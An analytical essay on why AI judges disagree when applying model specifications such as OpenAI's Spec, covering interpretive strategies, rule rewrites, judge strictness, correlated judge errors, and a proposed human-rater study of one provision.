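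He and colleagues wrote twelve interpretive strategies, or instructions for reading a rule, based on the methods of American courts. The narrow strategy resembles textualism, which keeps to the words of a statute, and the broad one resembles purposivism, which considers the statute's purpose. The other ten come from more specific canons that judges use.

To find a model's default reading, the researchers compared its verdict without an interpretive strategy to its verdicts under a narrow and a broad strategy, using only conversations where those two strategies gave opposite results. All five models leaned broad on average, but this varied by rule. On "minimize existential risks for humanity", broad readings dominated entirely, while most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. The models largely shared a default, so clustering them would probably produce one group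 on many of these rules.

When a researcher assigns strategies to judges by prompt, the researcher knows in advance which judge holds which reading, as Welinder and colleagues did when they told some annotators to sort greebles by height and others by colour. The labels then show whether the choice of reading changes the verdict, but not whether any rater would adopt the narrow reading without the instruction. When an analyst instead discovers groups in the labels, the analyst knows that some raters do judge differently but has to work out why.

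Assigned strategies can also create disagreement about a clear rule, because a model may follow an instruction to read narrowly even where the text rules out a narrow reading. Twelve instructions need not produce twelve readings. He and colleagues found that four strategies often accounted for most of the variation. The two approaches could still complement each other, since an analyst who finds a group of human raters could check which assigned strategy best reproduces their labels.

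### What instructions and rewrites change

He and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they took the five rules that divided the models most, told all five judges to follow the same strategy, and collected verdicts on 5,000 conversations. Judges without a strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on each rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about benefiting humanity.

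Entropy can rise when the set of permitted strategies shrinks, although He and colleagues expect, in theory, that it will fall or stay the same. If nine of twelve interpreters pass a reply and three flag it, entropy is 0.81 bits. Removing six of the nine leaves an even split, which raises entropy to 1 bit.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played all twelve interpreters by following each strategy in turn. A smaller model proposed rewrites, and the researchers looked for those that lowered entropy. On 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting, entropy fell sharply for all five rules:

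| Original demand | Rewritten demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, property and similar rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, religion and expression | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
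| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the first rewrite turned a duty to oppose torture into a ban on promoting it. The bread recipe clearly complies with the ban but only arguably fulfils the duty, which probably explains much of the drop in entropy. The second and third rewrites make a similar change. The last two still impose a duty, so something else must have increased agreement there. Lower entropy shows that the interpreters agree more, but He and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended.

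The result also comes from only one model's answers to twelve prompts. To find out whether people who disagreed over the original wording would agree on the new one, researchers would have to give both versions to human raters.

### Different interpretations or a stricter judge

Zhang and colleagues did not assign readings of OpenAI's Spec to their three AI judges, which reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 on 5,000 replies. They checked disagreements among the judges and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the Spec rather than to oversight or error. They also report that no judge was consistently strict or lenient.

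The paper's three examples support this. In one, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provides it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the reply as inaccurate because it left out established theories. OpenAI's o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. It is unclear whether the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy covers omissions, so this is a good candidate for a pair of rival readings. In another example, o3 flagged a reply explaining how a bank might score loan applications because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Claude passed it as an educational example.

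Three examples can't establish how common such cases are, but the published percentages allow a rough test. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies and o3 flagged 35.5%, a difference of 12.6 points, and the two disagreed on 32.5%. The share that only Claude flagged must therefore be (32.5 + 12.6)/2, about 22.5%, and the share that only o3 flagged about 9.9%. The same sum works for the other pairs:

| Pair of judges | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
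|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Claude was the strictest judge overall. More than twice as many replies were flagged only by Claude as were flagged only by o3. But strictness can't fully explain why Gemini and o3 disagreed on 23% of replies, because they flagged almost equally often. Either they interpreted parts of the Spec differently or their verdicts were partly random. Comparing the ratio of Gemini-only to o3-only flags across clauses would help to tell these explanations apart, since a difference in strictness alone would keep the ratio constant.

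Other studies also found that some judges were stricter on average than others. Ahmed and colleagues compared three AI judges across the documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most permissive under nearly every document and for nearly every model it judged, and GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest. The differences were small, mostly within 0.05 of the average on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed near the average except under Anthropic's document, where it was somewhat harsher.

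In a more recent test, Rhodes and Singer (2026, *BMMS*) built prompts from clauses in eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the replies of several models, then had a Google model and an OpenAI model grade the same replies. On 40 prompts that tested GPT-4o against hard constraints in the Model Spec, the Google judge found violations in 9 replies (22.5%), Claude in 14 (35.0%) and the OpenAI judge in 17 (42.5%).

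The differences in strictness extended well beyond those 40 prompts. The OpenAI judge gave all seven models lower compliance scores than Claude did, by 0.098 on average. The Google judge gave six of the seven higher scores than Claude did, and the average shift was 0.037. The ranking of the models barely changed. Judges agreed least about the weaker models, and Rhodes and Singer suggest that weaker models produce more borderline replies. A strictness model would also predict this lower agreement.

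Strictness doesn't explain everything here either. The Google judge scored only one model lower than Claude did, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also from Google, and the difference was 0.087. The totals of 9, 14 and 17 also don't show whether the OpenAI judge flagged all nine replies that the Google judge flagged.

These results are compatible with what Zhang and colleagues say about individual cases, because a judge can be stricter on average and still pass replies that a lenient judge flags. But they make disagreement weaker evidence of ambiguity, because some disagreements will come from a judge that is stricter under every clause, and rewriting one clause would not change that. A maker's models aren't always the strict ones. OpenAI's o3 flagged the fewest replies in Zhang and colleagues' test, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were the strictest judges in the other two tests.

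### One list of principles, several verdicts

A judge who reads a whole document must also decide what to do when its clauses conflict. In the third example from Zhang and colleagues, a user wants a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the chatbot declines. Gemini judged the refusal acceptable, citing a clause that allows polite pushback. Claude flagged it, citing a clause that lets users have their own text transformed. The two judges may have understood both clauses the same way but disagreed about which takes priority.

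Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much verdicts depend on the procedure used to apply a constitution. Their constitutions are lists of principles that an AI model inferred from people's choices between pairs of replies, rather than published specifications. The researchers kept each list fixed and compared procedures for turning it into a verdict, which they call executors. One executor is an AI model that reads the whole list and picks the better reply. Another takes a separate vote on each principle and goes with the majority. These two picked the same reply 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, agreement rose to 78%.

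That disagreement is mostly about how to combine principles, like the dispute over unweighted rubric criteria that Pan and colleagues describe. So a study of one provision has to ask raters about that provision alone.

Clifford and colleagues also compared models on single principles. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% to 73% of the time. One model run twice on the same material agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. So of the 27 or 28 percentage points of disagreement between models, 19.5 would also appear between two runs of the same model. That leaves only about 8 points, less than a third, for differences between models, though the researchers conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in interpretation. A panel that runs each judge once cannot separate these differences from variation between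 runs of the same model.

### Why AI judges make weak schools

Small panels are the first problem with grouping raters by their labels. With three judges, one pair will have the highest agreement even if no two judges share a reading of the guideline. In Zhang and colleagues' data, o3 and Gemini agreed most, at 76.8%, but without a fourth judge who might agree with either of them or with Claude, concluding that they share a reading would be guesswork.

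Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because AI judges tend to make the same errors. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between pairs, the panel carries as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

separate judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, roughly 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\rho$. At the correlation of 0.36 in that study, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 2.8.

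Choosing varied judges helps only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

When an analyst groups raters by their labels, several AI judges who agree may be repeating one opinion. A new model that joins an existing group may add less evidence than a new person would, because it may have learned from similar data. The correlations within model families also suggest that clustering might sort judges by maker. These studies count errors against a reference answer, so where a provision has two defensible readings, some "errors" could reflect the reading that the reference rejects. Even so,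 two or three independent opinions are too few to establish that a group exists.

AI judges may also converge on one reading and hide a dispute among people, as the 26 AI judges in the Thai bar study did. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models reached a kappa of 0.60 on 90 items, while the two human raters, a non-expert and a professional team, reached 0.17. The humans' disagreement may have been noise, so it isn't evidence of rival readings among people. But the models' agreement alone would have made the task look much clearer than people found it.

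Disagreement among AI judges is more useful than agreement for finding unclear rules. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), models from different vendors apply a written constitution to real conversations. When they disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models come from different vendors because those from one family share biases, so agreement within a family doesn't show that the text is clear.

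### A study of one provision

A study looking for schools of interpretation among human raters could start with the statement on imminent harm in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, which Ahmed and colleagues used. The dispute over CPR provides two possible readings before anyone labels a reply. One follows the statement's wording, so a reply must disclaim expertise and stay generic. The other follows its purpose, so a reply must do whatever is most likely to prevent the harm.

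Sixty people would be enough for a first panel. A reading held by one in five would then have about 12 adherents, the number that suffices to recover an answer key. Every rater would label the same 240 replies, working alone and without AI help. Editors would choose the replies from the text, before seeing any labels:

| Kind of reply | Number | Wording reading | Purpose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
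| Gives exact life-saving steps, with no disclaimer | 20 | Flag | Pass |
| Disclaims expertise and stays generic when the user needs exact steps | 20 | Pass | Flag |
| Breaks the statement on either reading, such as mocking a user who smells gas | 20 | Flag | Flag |
| Complies on either reading | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Borderline in tone, such as slightly judgmental | 40 | Depends on strictness | Depends on strictness |
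| Replies to judge under five other provisions, 24 for each | 120 | – | – |

In the first two rows, each reading is stricter than the other once, so a general difference in strictness between raters can't produce the same pattern of labels. The five other provisions should include one on a related subject, such as OpenAI's rule on regulated advice, and one that leaves little to interpret, such as its rule that refusals should be brief. The other three should cover unrelated topics and include borderline replies.

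The analyst would fix the following checks in advance:

1. Exclude anyone who mislabels more than four of the 40 replies with an obvious answer. Someone who passes everything would get 20 of them wrong.
2. Form the groups on half of the 40 disputed replies and measure agreement on the other half. Compare the result with shuffled tables.
3. Ask the raters to label the 40 disputed replies again four weeks later.
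4. Have raters highlight the words in the reply and in the statement that decided each verdict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) shows why this helps. Annotators of hateful posts who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as those who chose the same label, which suggests different thresholds rather than inattention.
5. Write down the rule that each group seems to follow. Ask five readers who haven't seen the labels, or the size of the groups, whether the statement permits each rule.

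A second panel of 90 new raters would then label only the 120 replies about imminent harm. Thirty would read the original statement, which would test whether the same groups form again. Thirty would read a version with an added sentence that permits exact steps in an emergency, and thirty would read a version with an added sentence that forbids them.

At a minute and a half per reply, each person on the first panel would need seven hours, including the repeat session, and each person on the second would need three. The two panels would take 690 hours in total, or about $9,900 before platform fees at the $14.33 an hour that Ahmed and colleagues paid. Ten AI models from different makers could each label the same replies three times at little extra cost. The analyst should leave the models' labels out when grouping the human raters, and use them to check whether an AI panel would have found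 the same split.

| View | Disputed replies | Other provisions | Readers' verdict on the rules | Effect of the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools of thought | Two groups cross | The groups dissolve | Both rules fit the text | Nearly everyone follows the reading it states |
| Shared mistake | The groups may cross | The groups dissolve | One rule contradicts the text | Nearly everyone follows it, but pointing to the overlooked words works too |
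| Strictness | One group flags more of both kinds | The same group flags more everywhere | No separate rules | The gap remains on borderline replies |
| Values | The groups may cross | They return on related subjects | The rules concern emergencies, not the wording | Some raters keep their earlier verdicts |

To test whether raters overlooked words in the original statement, the analyst would show each group the relevant part during the repeat session and ask for the verdicts again. This has to come after the raters have relabelled the disputed replies, because seeing the text earlier would spoil the measure of consistency.

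The study might find no groups. If no grouping beat the shuffled tables but raters gave the same verdicts again after four weeks, each rater would have a settled view of their own. If their verdicts changed, most of the disagreement would be noise.

The same groups might also appear under all five other provisions, with one always following the wording and the other always following the purpose. Adding a sentence to the statement on imminent harm would then settle only one of many disputes. OpenAI would do better to add a general instruction on how to read the whole Spec, like the strategies He and colleagues gave their judges.
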